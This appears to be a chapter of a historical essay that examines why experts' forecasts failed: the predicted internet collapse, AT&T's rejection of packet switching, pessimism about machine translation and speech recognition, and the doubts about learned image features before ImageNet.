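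The AOL outage is also weak evidence for overload, Metcalfe's main reason for his prediction. Lewis (1996), in *Netstorms*, listed the outage in support of the prediction, but described it as happening during a software change. The rest of the internet also kept running while AOL's service was down.

His argument about money failed because it considered only flat fees. These may well have been too low to pay for the network's growth, but investors were willing to pay in advance. In the late 1990s they financed so many fibre-optic lines that several of the companies laying them later went bankrupt. Visitors did not stay away either. In January 1997, Bradner (*Was Bob a year too early?*) found users, traffic and sites still growing "at an astonishing rate".

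Metcalfe's argument about video, which Elon University quotes in full, was that the internet would have none in 1996, either because computers would fail to deliver it or because they would succeed and the network would fail to carry it. Without video, he argued, the internet could not keep growing. He had a reasonable case that the network of 1996 could not carry much video. But his conclusion also assumed that growth required video, and the internet kept growing with text, pictures and email. The security breaches and the quarrels over standards did not bring the network down either.

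Even if there was a sound reason to expect trouble, it did not follow that the trouble would come in 1996. Metcalfe repeated the prediction in a column in March of that year, which Khare (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*. His new evidence was a forecast that the internet would move from "intoxication" to "hangover", which an analyst at the market research firm IDC had made after polling colleagues. Metcalfe disclosed that he was a director of IDC.

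His experience was with Ethernet, a related kind of network that usually has one owner, who can decide to enlarge it. The internet joined thousands of networks whose owners made separate decisions about spending, and his forecast depended on what those owners would do.

### What Metcalfe conceded and what operators answered

In April 1997 Metcalfe ate his column in front of about 1,000 people at a World Wide Web conference in California. He then posted *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997) to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, whose members run internet networks. He admitted that he had been wrong about a gigalapse in 1996, but added "we were lucky" and "I stand by my story". He maintained that the internet had bogged down, suffered large outages and still needed much more cooperation among providers.

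One engineer on the list went through the column point by point and gave Metcalfe credit for four of ten predictions, most of them about money, but for none of the catastrophes. The engineer also warned that the number of users was growing so fast that an outage of a billion user-hours might well happen one day, but said this would not prove Metcalfe right. Another objected to measuring a collapse by the total hours lost, arguing that the internet would have collapsed only if a failure in one network had spread to others, as failures can in an overloaded power grid.

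Bradner, who worked on Harvard University's network and was one of the prediction's best-informed critics, had argued with Metcalfe throughout 1996. He similarly wrote that the internet is a collection of providers, so it is hard to imagine all of it failing together, though he conceded that users waiting for a page don't care which part is broken. But he also warned that fibre was running short, that it was uncertain whether manufacturers could supply fast enough routers, and that he could not see how providers would keep ahead of demand. Metcalfe's crunch, he wrote, might really be on its way. In March 1999 Ferguson (1999), in *[flashback] Dern response to Metcalfe critique of Dern 'net collapse?' piece (fwd)*, sent the operators' list an old satire about Metcalfe with the reminder that "the Internet is still here".

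### Warnings that change the outcome

A network becomes overloaded only if traffic grows faster than capacity. Metcalfe expected this to happen, but operators lost customers if they let their lines fill up, so they used investors' money to buy faster lines and routers. Engineers had already dealt with a worse problem. In 1986, parts of the internet nearly stopped working because computers that received no reply kept resending the same data, which added to the congestion. Van Jacobson of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory changed the software so that senders slow down when the network loses their data. Since then, overload has usually slowed the internet rather than stopped it.

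Metcalfe's December 1995 prediction was wrong even if his columns helped to prevent the failure, because he predicted that the internet would fail, not that it would fail unless somebody acted. The South China Morning Post suggested that if the internet was becoming faster and more reliable, readers should thank Metcalfe and his columns. To credit him with a correct conditional prediction, a scorer would need evidence that operators changed their plans because of his warning and that the network would otherwise have failed.

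His columns may have helped a little, but there is no good evidence that they prevented a collapse. He had spent 1996 calling for more organised cooperation among providers, and in April 1997 he complained in a message to operators that they still were not cooperating enough. By his own account, the change he wanted had not taken place, yet the collapse had not happened either. Operators also had commercial reasons to add capacity, and probably knew without reading his columns that their lines were full.

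A warning can be worth making even if its forecast is wrong, because an easy repair may be sensible even when the disaster it guards against is unlikely. But a forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for the repairs. In this case the repairs were fairly predictable, because congestion was easy to notice and harmful to ignore. The pessimism about neural networks, by contrast, discouraged the research that might have disproved it.

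### AT&T's response to packet switching

Thirty years before Metcalfe's column, telephone engineers had maintained that a network of this kind could not work. A telephone call then held a complete path from one end to the other for as long as it lasted. Around 1960 Paul Baran began designing a network that could survive a nuclear attack. He was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. His network would cut every message into blocks of 1,024 bits and send each block separately through a mesh of switching stations, by whatever route was open. Donald Davies, a British researcher who had the same idea independently, called the blocks packets. Baran's simulations showed that even if an attack destroyed half the stations or more, a mesh with three or four times the minimum number of links would keep nearly all the surviving stations in contact.

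Baran needed AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance communication in the United States. He described its objections in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) and again to Wired in 2001. Each of the main technical objections had a basis in the telephone network or the computers of the time.

| Objection | Experience behind it | Baran's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A signal cannot pass through many switches. | Noise built up at every link, so AT&T allowed five at most. | Digital equipment restores a clean signal at each station. |
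| The blocks will never find their way. | A telephone exchange set up the path before the call began. | In simulations, stations that started with no information soon learned the routes. |
| Every station will need a huge computer. | Computers filled rooms and often broke down. | A design on paper required only modest equipment. |

RAND published the answers in eleven volumes in 1964, but they did not persuade people at AT&T's headquarters. Baran recalled that an older engineer at a meeting there asked whether he really meant to open the switch before the traffic had come out at the far end of the country. When Baran said yes, the engineer began explaining how a telephone works. On an analogue line the signal arrives almost at once, so opening the switch cuts off the call.

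AT&T also had a commercial motive. According to Baran, Jack Osterman, one of its managers, replied that the network couldn't possibly work, and that if it did, the company would be "damned if we are going to allow creation of a competitor to ourselves". But self-interest doesn't explain all of the resistance. Engineers who worked on digital transmission at Bell Labs, AT&T's own research division, understood the proposal easily and liked it, but headquarters dismissed them as impractical. Age doesn't fully explain it either, since Baran met young analogue engineers with the same difficulty. The engineers who judged the idea well had worked with digital circuits.

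AT&T turned down the Air Force's offer to pay for the network, but in about 1966 an Air Force review committee recommended going ahead without the company. The Defense Department then assigned the work to an agency that Baran considered incompetent in digital technology. He feared that a botched attempt would be taken for years as proof that the idea was unsound, so he and a friend in the Pentagon had the money withheld.

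Larry Roberts met similar objections when he planned the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network, which connected its first four sites by December 1969. In *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (1995), he recalls that communications professionals reacted angrily. Their most common technical objection was that the switching stations would quickly run out of space to store waiting packets. Once the network was running without that problem, they predicted instead that it would never be economic without a government subsidy.

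Roberts blames two assumptions that came from telephony. The first was that traffic would flow fairly steadily, as speech does, but computers send data in bursts. Roberts puts their peak rate at about eight times their average, so a line reserved for one computer would carry only about an eighth of what it could. The second was that computing was expensive. Packet switching saves on lines but needs more computing, and in 1974 Roberts worked out how the two costs had changed. In the early 1960s, computing cost so much that packet switching was the more expensive method. By about 1969 it had become cheaper, and its advantage then widened quickly. This fits well with the Air Force committee's finding, which Baran remembered as putting the cost of his network slightly above that of a conventional one.

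Both accounts were given decades later by people on the winning side, and the AT&T engineers might have described their reasons differently. But Roberts's figures make the engineers look better than his anecdotes do. An engineer who said in 1962 that packet switching would cost too much was right at the time. That stopped being true within about seven years because computers got cheaper, which engineers could not have foreseen from their experience with telephones.

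Baran had once made the same kind of mistake about computers. In his first job, at the company building Univac, an early commercial computer, he heard older colleagues estimate that the whole market might be a dozen machines. Programming even a simple problem took a roomful of people, and the parts kept failing. He concluded that computers had no future and left for a firm that distributed televisions and serviced radios. He later said that programming languages and better ways of detecting faulty parts soon made nonsense of that conclusion.

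## Machine translation: missing knowledge and the ceiling on statistics

While Baran was designing his network, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was arguing that computers would never translate as well as people. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalls taking up machine translation at MIT in May 1951, and thinks that a year later he was the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year. He visited nearly all the main American groups that autumn.

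Many of these groups were still aiming for translation that needed no human help and was as good as a professional's. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was close, but Bar-Hillel thought they had solved only the easy problems.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to that survey, built the case on one short example. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The text continues: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose a different word for each. Readers choose the playpen without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. His argument runs as follows:

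1. To choose correctly, a reader must know how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens usually are.
2. The text does not contain that knowledge, and other sentences call for other facts, so a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary.
3. Nobody can give a machine such an encyclopedia.
4. Therefore fully automatic translation cannot match a qualified translator.

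Colleagues who heard the argument usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. He accepted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

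He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occurred, anyone who promised professional-quality translations would need a human editor to check the output.

Bar-Hillel also attacked an idea that had helped to start the field. In a 1949 memorandum, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had suggested that enough of the words around an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this works for intelligent readers, who can understand the middle word of a book once they have read the whole book, but only because they bring their own knowledge to the page. He called it a "fateful fallacy" to assume that the same held for a computer. His example was a program that picks the meaning of "pen" from the words near it. It would be right about "The pen was in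 the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen", because the neighbouring words are the same.

### What learning from text did to the premises

The premise about sizes describes well how people read the sentence. Macklovitch (1995) adds that a reader needs to reason about the sizes as well as know them. But the example is an easier test for machines than it looks, because a program that only counted words could guess "playpen" from the nearby word "toy". The two inkstand sentences are harder because no count of neighbouring words can distinguish them.

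Bar-Hillel was wrong to assume that people would have to supply the encyclopedia. A language model picks up that knowledge by learning to predict words. People write about pens in pockets and toys in playpens, and hardly ever about boxes inside fountain pens. A network predicts billions of sentences better if its weights reflect which things fit inside which, so training pushes the weights in that direction. Bar-Hillel was right that no machine could store every fact separately. A language model instead uses the same weights for many facts, including comparisons between numbers of chairs that no one ever wrote down.

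Bar-Hillel had once come close to describing such a system. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he estimated that accurate, fully automatic translation would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that learn, or both. A language model with 500 billion 16-bit weights occupies 8 trillion bits, all of them learned.

Weaver's idea has therefore done better than Bar-Hillel expected. A language model translates a text using only the surrounding words and its own weights, and together these are usually enough to determine the meaning. But Bar-Hillel was right that the words alone are not enough, because the weights have to supply the knowledge that a human reader would bring to the text.

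### "Never" and "not in the foreseeable future"

Bar-Hillel stated his claim more strongly in some places than in others, sometimes within one text. In 1953 he limited it to the near future. Nirenburg (1995) quotes another of his early papers, which limits a similar claim to machines without a "semantic organ" and allows that the situation might soon change. He had dropped the time limit by the time he published *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

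| Source | Wording | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1953 | "out of the question in the near future" | A few years |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 (appendix) | "no existing or imaginable program" | All time |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 (same appendix) | "out of the question for the foreseeable future" | Perhaps a few decades |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 (survey) | "not only in the near future but altogether" | All time |
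| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | "will never approach" the quality of qualified translators | All time |

His claims with a time limit were right, and held for about half a century, but his claims about all time were wrong. He had shown that no existing program had the necessary knowledge and that nobody had a serious plan for supplying it. This was strong evidence about the next ten years, but very weak evidence about methods that no one had yet invented.

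He could imagine the kind of program that eventually worked. In the 1960 survey he wrote that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense" would never translate consistently well, which has turned out to be correct. Yet two years later he called speculation about learning machines premature at best and reckless fantasy at worst. "Premature" was fair, because nobody in 1962 could train a network with several layers, but that didn't justify saying "never".

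Two of his warnings have held up better than his main argument. He expected removing the final errors to take far more effort than removing all the earlier ones, and called the contrary belief the "80% fallacy". He also objected to programs that print only the most likely translation. If such a program is right 95 percent of the time, he argued, readers who can't check the original won't notice the other 5 percent, because the sentences read smoothly. He preferred a machine that would offer an editor several possible translations. Modern systems mostly give a single translation, and users still find fluent mistranslations hard to catch.

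### ALPAC and Pierce's letter

In April 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it, under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In its report, ALPAC (1966), the committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", by which it meant translation without human editing.

Much of its case was about cost. Readers of unedited machine translations in physics worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the output removed the saving, since the US Air Force spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation but could buy human translation under contract for $33. The committee also found that the government had more translators available than it could use.

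The committee thought a sudden success in machine translation very unlikely, but conceded that nobody could rule one out. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical some day but could not guess when. It also recommended that research on language and computers continue to be supported as science.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that the committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian. The committee's report nevertheless ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and left both the public and other scientists thinking that machine translation was hopeless. Nelson (1967), reporting the findings in *Science*, suggested that they might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". As with *Perceptrons*, the decline had started before the report. Harvard, Michigan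 and the University of Washington had already ended their projects, and Georgetown University's had received no money since 1963. The committee's forecast was sound for the next decade, but the broader conclusion that people drew from it was wrong.

Pierce himself went further in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* about speech recognition. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which borrows the letter's title, summarises his reasoning. He argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that defeats a foreigner who speaks English fluently. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type any speech would need "an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to those of a native speaker". He thought even specialised recognisers could do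 very little, and called the research deceitful and a waste of money.

John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, drafted a reply that November. He agreed that speakers leave out many sounds and that transcribing their words often requires understanding them, but he did not think this made the research hopeless. He argued that nobody yet knew how far sound and grammar alone would go, and that an imperfect transcript might still be useful. A program that takes spoken commands could also rule out those that made no sense, as a human listener would. Researchers could add a better treatment of meaning once someone had developed it.

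The two men agreed that recognisers could correctly identify about 95 percent of words from a small vocabulary. Pierce saw no economic use for that. McCarthy thought that computers ten times as fast, with a screen showing the machine's interpretation of the speech, might make it useful for limited jobs. His laboratory already had a demonstration. The Computer History Museum's *Hear/Here footage from Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL)*, from that spring, shows a computer-controlled arm carrying out commands such as "pick up the small block in the lower left-hand corner".

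McCarthy also complained that Pierce had already shut down speech recognition at Bell Laboratories, and suspected that the letter was really meant for the people who funded such work elsewhere. Furui agrees that the view in the letter stopped the research at Bell. It resumed several years later, when the Japanese telephone company NTT sent a researcher named Itakura there.

Pierce was right that general speech recognition was a long way off, but wrong to think it would require something like a native speaker's intelligence. By the late 2010s the best systems, which had nothing like that intelligence, made about as many mistakes with recorded telephone conversations as professional transcribers did. He was also right that sound alone would not be enough. Successful recognisers combined sound with estimates of which words were likely to follow which, and a group at IBM began working on such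 estimates within a few years of his letter.

### IBM's statistical method

Frederick Jelinek, a specialist in the mathematics of communication, took charge of IBM's speech recognition group in 1972. Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a lecture from 2009, explains that the group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The recogniser's job was to work out the most probable original. In 1987 some of the group began to apply the same idea to translation from French. They pretended that a French writer had first thought of an English sentence E, and that the channel had turned it into the French sentence F. To translate F, the computer looks for the English sentence that makes this product as large as possible:

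P(E) × P(F given E)

P(E) is the probability that someone would write E at all, so it favours good English. P(F given E) is the probability that E would come out as F in French, so it favours faithful translations. Take *J'ai faim*, which is literally "I have hunger", with some invented figures:

| English candidate | P(E) | P(F given E) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 1 in 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 in 1 billion |
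| I am hungry | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 100 in 1 billion |

The literal version matches the French more closely, but English speakers write it so rarely that the idiomatic version scores 200 times as high.

The group estimated P(F given E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. For P(E), they multiplied the probabilities of each word given the two words before it, which they estimated by counting. If "in the" occurs 10,000 times in a large collection of English text and "pen" follows it twice, the probability of "pen" after "in the" is 2 in 10,000. One three-word sequence missing from the collection would make the whole product zero, so the group mixed in the frequencies of two-word sequences and single words.

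The computer did all this without a grammar or a dictionary. None of the researchers spoke French when they started, although several then took a two-week course. The three-word model could not have used Bar-Hillel's clue about sizes, because when it reaches the last word of "The box was in the pen", it uses only the two preceding words, "in the", and not "box".

The group submitted its first results to COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics. In a review dated 1 March 1988, an anonymous specialist wrote that the statistical approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." In the part of the review that Jelinek reproduces, the specialist cites a history of the field but does not explain why the approach should fail in 1988. Computers in 1950 could not have processed the millions of words of parliamentary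 debate that the group's method depended on, so a failure then was poor evidence about that method.

The IBM researchers also doubted that word sequences were enough. Jelinek remembers that they found their own model crude and were "sure" that a suitable use of grammar would improve it. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster for a large collection of English sentences with the grammatical structure marked, so that a computer could learn grammar from examples. They also hoped that knowing whether the preceding words were nouns or verbs would help predict the next one, but it did not. More elaborate models brought some improvement, though Jelinek thought it hardly worth the trouble once the internet provided enormous amounts of text. The IBM researchers shared much of their critics' pessimism about word sequences and differed mainly in wanting the grammar to come from data too.

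### Wilks's case for a ceiling

Yorick Wilks of the University of Sheffield had worked since the 1970s on a rival approach, building programs that represent meaning with symbols. In *Stone Soup and the French Room*, Wilks (1994) admitted that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics had thought possible, but gave several reasons to think that purely statistical methods had a natural ceiling.

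Wilks's most direct argument drew on the record of IBM's system. By his account, pure statistics had "topped out" with about 40 percent of sentences translated acceptably. IBM had then added tables of word forms, distinctions between word senses and other linguistic knowledge. Wilks compared this to the folk tale of stone soup, in which the statistics were the stone and the linguistic knowledge was the vegetables that gave the soup all its flavour. This was good evidence that IBM's statistical method of the early 1990s needed supplementing. But the figure came from one group, using one kind of model and roughly 100 million words of text in each language, so it could not show what a better model with more text would do.

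Wilks also noticed that 40 to 50 percent was close to a well-known estimate that English is about 50 percent redundant, meaning that people can guess roughly half of a text from the rest. He suggested that this might be the ceiling. But redundancy measures how predictable a text is, and there is no obvious reason it should equal the share of sentences a machine can translate.

Wilks next cited unpublished tests supervised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. IBM's system did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, an established commercial program, on texts that neither had trained on, and its quality varied more from one text to another. Wilks also gave the best reason not to make too much of these results. IBM had reached its current level in about four years, and SYSTRAN had needed three to four years to get equally far with French, so on those figures the new approach was improving about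 as fast as the old one had.

The argument from alignment is weaker, because translations can be more accurate than the alignment they are learned from. Before the system could learn, IBM had to align the texts by matching each English sentence with its French translation. Wilks said that IBM claimed to match only 80 percent correctly, and asked how translations could ever be more accurate than that. But the errors involve many different words. Suppose *chien* ("dog") occurs in 1,000 French sentences, and 200 of them are paired with the wrong English sentence. "Dog" will still appear in most of the 800 correct pairs, while the wrong pairs will contain hundreds of unrelated words. A computer that looks for the English word most reliably paired with *chien* will still choose "dog". More data makes the right word easier to distinguish, even if the share of wrong pairs stays the same.

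Wilks also revived Bar-Hillel's argument. To translate "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" into a language with grammatical gender, a translator must decide who fell, which requires knowing what happens when people are shot at. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method getting this right, or purely statistical methods summarising a text or answering questions about it. Language models now do all these things. Wilks did see how this might happen. He wrote that any pattern in language will leave statistical traces in a large enough collection of text, but he doubted that anyone could gather enough text or do the necessary calculation.

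### Counting the table

That doubt rested on a calculation that was hard to dispute in 1994. IBM's model used sequences of three words, and Wilks wrote that even four would be "computationally prohibitive". But in every language, words can depend on others much further away. In the sentence about the soldiers, "women" is four words before "several".

A complete table of three-word sequences has an entry for every combination of three words, and making the sequences one word longer multiplies the size of the table by the size of the vocabulary. IBM's speech recogniser of the 1980s had a small vocabulary of 5,000 words. A collection of 100 million words contains at most about 100 million different sequences of any given length.

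| Words in sequence | Possible sequences | Most that 100 million words of text could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 million | All of them |
| 3 | 125 billion | 0.08 percent |
| 4 | 625 trillion | 0.000016 percent |
| 5 | About 3 quintillion | 0.000000003 percent |

Most of these sequences are nonsense, and a computer only has to store the ones it has seen. But the longer the sequence, the more often an ordinary one will be missing from the table. The computer then has to fall back on shorter sequences, so the longer window brings little benefit.

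More text and larger computers raised the limit. In 2007 Google researchers described translation systems that used counts of five-word sequences from up to two trillion words of text. Wilks was wrong that nobody could go beyond three words. But adding two words took about 20,000 times as much text, which suggests that his view of tables was basically right.

He then took the idea to an extreme, joking that if a computer could use sequences of 75,000 words, "the generation of whole novels would be trivial". He meant this to be impossible. With a 5,000-word vocabulary, the number of such sequences has more than 277,000 digits.

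### How neural networks avoid the table

A neural network calculates the probability of the next word instead of looking it up in a table. It represents each word as a list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the other weights. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. If "the puppy slept in the basket" appears often in the training text, the network can give a sensible probability to "the kitten slept in the basket" even if that sentence never appears, while a table treats the two as unrelated entries.

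Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal described a language model of this kind in 2003. The saving is easy to work out for a small example. Suppose that each of 5,000 words has a list of 100 numbers, that the network reads the last ten words, and that it has one hidden layer of 500 units:

- Lists for the words: 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 numbers
- Connections from the ten words to the hidden layer: 10 × 100 × 500 = 500,000 weights
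- Connections from the hidden layer to the 5,000 possible next words: 500 × 5,000 = 2.5 million weights

The total is 3.5 million weights. Reading an eleventh word adds 50,000, or about 1.4 percent. In a table, an eleventh word would multiply the number of possible entries by 5,000.

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and tried it first on translation. For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the word it is working on with the keys of the other words available to it, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In "The inkstand was in the pen", the network can give "inkstand" a large share when it interprets "pen". It also has information about word order, so it can distinguish this sentence from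 "The pen was in the inkstand". The same weights produce the queries, keys and values for every word, so a longer text does not need a larger network. It does need more computing, because in the basic design the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

Leading language models can now take in far more than 75,000 words at once and write at the length of a novel. Wilks's remark was therefore correct as a conditional, except perhaps for "trivial", since length is the easy part of writing a novel. Like Amdahl and the lithography experts, he did the arithmetic correctly but treated as fixed something that later changed. He assumed that a statistical model of language must be a table of counts.

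On the narrow reading, Wilks was right about the system he examined. Tables of three-word sequences did not lead to excellent translation, and IBM was already adding to them. But he was wrong on the broad reading, because he expected machine translation to keep using symbolic structures such as grammars and word senses, and thought the only remaining question was how best to obtain them. Current systems learn from text without anyone specifying such structures, and they still estimate the probability of each word from the words before it, as IBM's did. Learning from data later overtook design by hand in other areas of computing too.

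### Where translation stands now

In his 2009 lecture, Jelinek said that the statistical approach clearly dominated translation but that researchers were "very far from solving the problems". The largest improvements came later, when neural networks replaced tables of counts in the mid-2010s and general language models then overtook specialised translation systems. Between widely used languages, these models' translations of news, manuals and correspondence are now often hard to tell from a professional's.

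This has made translation harder to measure. The organisers of the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's best-known annual comparison, covered 30 language pairs and deliberately chose difficult texts. They subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

Human translators were still clearly better than machines at translating literature in 2025. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared published translations of literary passages with the output of nine machine systems, in four language pairs. The published versions were consistently better, and the machines translated more literally and with less variety. But the result depended on how people judged the translations. Evaluators who picked the best and worst versions usually preferred the human one. When evaluators marked individual errors, as the industry does for other kinds of text, they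 scored nearly 60 percent of the human translations no better than a machine's. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller.

People also translate better than machines in languages with little written text to train on. Wilks's doubts about data have partly held up here. He pointed out that IBM depended on an unusually large set of matched translations, and that few languages had anything similar. Language models need less matched text because they learn a lot from ordinary writing in each language, but many of the world's languages have little of that either.

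Clients still commonly pay a human editor, as Bar-Hillel expected, to check machine translations of contracts or medical instructions, where a single mistake that reads smoothly could do serious harm. But the standard he set in 1960 was the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and he was thinking mainly of scientific and technical texts. Machines probably now meet that standard for many such texts in major languages. His pessimism would have held up longest for literary translation, which he said he was not qualified to discuss.

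## Computer vision: the belief that features had to be designed by hand

Computer vision is the branch of AI that gets computers to interpret pictures. Until 2012, most of its researchers believed that people had to decide what a program should measure in an image. Like Wilks in translation, they knew the task well and built rival systems. Then a neural network won a public contest by a wide margin, and most of them changed their minds within about a year.

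### How programs recognised objects

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness or colour. Nearly all of them change if a cat moves slightly to the left or the sun goes in. Researchers therefore converted the grid into features, which are measurements that such changes barely affect. The best-known features, SIFT and HOG, describe edges. A typical HOG program worked as follows:

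1. Divide the picture into small blocks, for example of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. At each pixel, measure how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction.
3. In each block, add up the changes by direction. With nine directions this gives nine numbers, called a histogram.
4. Adjust the histograms for local contrast and join them into one long list.
5. Multiply each number in the list by a weight and add the results. A high total means "cat".

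As in Rosenblatt's perceptron, training adjusted only the weights in the last step. But where Rosenblatt had set the earlier steps at random, vision researchers spent years refining them by hand. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) that the previous decade's progress in visual recognition had rested largely on SIFT and HOG, two kinds of hand-designed image features.

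A convolutional neural network learns the features as well. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and later layers apply more filters to the results. Backpropagation adjusts the weights in all the filters. Yann LeCun developed such networks at Bell Labs to read handwriting. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, one of his systems at one point read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States.

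### Why experts expected learned features to fall short

Photographs of everyday objects vary far more than handwritten digits, and researchers had few labelled ones to learn from. Caltech 101, a popular collection, had 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, or about 90 per category. A large network can memorise so few pictures without learning anything that helps with new ones. Hand-designed features need fewer examples because the designer has already supplied some knowledge, such as that edges matter more than overall brightness. Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* quotes LeCun as agreeing that his early networks would have done much worse than classical vision systems on datasets of a few thousand pictures.

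Many researchers also doubted that anyone could train a network with many layers. Hinton recalled in his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award that most of the machine learning community thought it "crazy" to start from random weights and expect small corrections to produce a good network. Like Minsky in the 1970s, they expected the training to get stuck.

The case against learned features therefore had three premises. Recognising objects takes a great deal of knowledge about how they look, there were too few labelled pictures to learn it from, and a deep network would get stuck even with enough of them. The first premise was right, and the second was right until 2009, when a group led by Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. The third was wrong, but researchers could not discover that with small datasets. In 2007 a mentor had told Li that she had taken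 her idea for ImageNet "way too far", and many people thought existing programs would gain little from so many pictures.

### The rejected paper

In about 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe the rejection in a prologue to a reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They say the conference objected that a paper relying on neural networks gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". Hinton says LeCun's program, which labelled the different parts of a scene, did better than the best existing methods. He remembers one reviewer writing that the paper "tells us nothing about computer vision because everything's learned".

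Both accounts come from the side that won. If they are accurate, the reviewer was not predicting a limit, because the program already performed better than its rivals. The reviewer complained that it did not explain how vision works. A scientific conference may reasonably want explanations, and the weights of a trained network are hard to interpret. But readers could still learn from the paper that people might not need to design the features. The reviewer also objected to learning itself, so greater accuracy could not have answered the objection.

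### The 2012 contest

Li's group launched an annual contest in 2010, using 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories for training. A program could name five categories for each test picture, and made an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report, gives the winning error rates as 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Both winners used features designed by hand. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

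In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights, which they had trained for five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Their error rate was 15.3 percent, and the next entry's was 26.2 percent. They had averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on extra pictures. Without those two the error rate was 16.4 percent, and with a single network it was 18.2 percent, so the extra pictures do not explain the victory. The best entry with designed features did slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

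The design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s, but his 1998 network had only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that the deep networks of the 1980s had lacked labelled data and computing power. Small networks trained on small datasets did lose to designed features, so the sceptics were wrong only if they meant that recognising objects in photographs would always require such features.

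The winners also wrote in their original paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets. By 2015 the winning error rate had fallen to 3.57 percent, although better network designs also contributed.

### A sceptic who named a test

Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the vision researchers who did not expect neural networks to compete with designed features. In a 2017 account, he recalls telling Hinton that Hinton would need results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used to convince the field. Networks did well on collections of tiny images, but vision researchers regarded these as toys. Hinton took the advice, and Malik likes to think that their conversation helped inspire the 2012 entry.

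Malik attended the workshop in Florence where Krizhevsky presented the result. He writes that everyone was impressed but that doubts remained. Naming the main object in a picture is easier than detection, which means finding every object and marking where it is. The result might also have been too fragile for other groups to reproduce, and the training method was not guaranteed to find good weights.

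Girshick, Malik and their colleagues tested the first doubt on PASCAL VOC, the field's standard detection benchmark, where progress had been slow since 2010. Their program picked out about 2,000 regions of each picture that might contain an object, stretched or squeezed each one to a fixed size, and passed it through a network like Krizhevsky's. The network turned each region into 4,096 numbers, which a simple classifier for each category used to score the region. PASCAL had too few pictures to train a large network, so they trained the network on ImageNet first and then adjusted it on PASCAL.

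The program scored 53.7 percent on a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A highly tuned system based on HOG scored 33.4 percent. Another system, which started from the same kind of candidate regions but described them with SIFT and similar features, scored 35.1 percent. That is the fairest comparison, so most of the gain must have come from the learned features. People had still designed the step that proposed the regions, so the vision researchers' experience remained useful.

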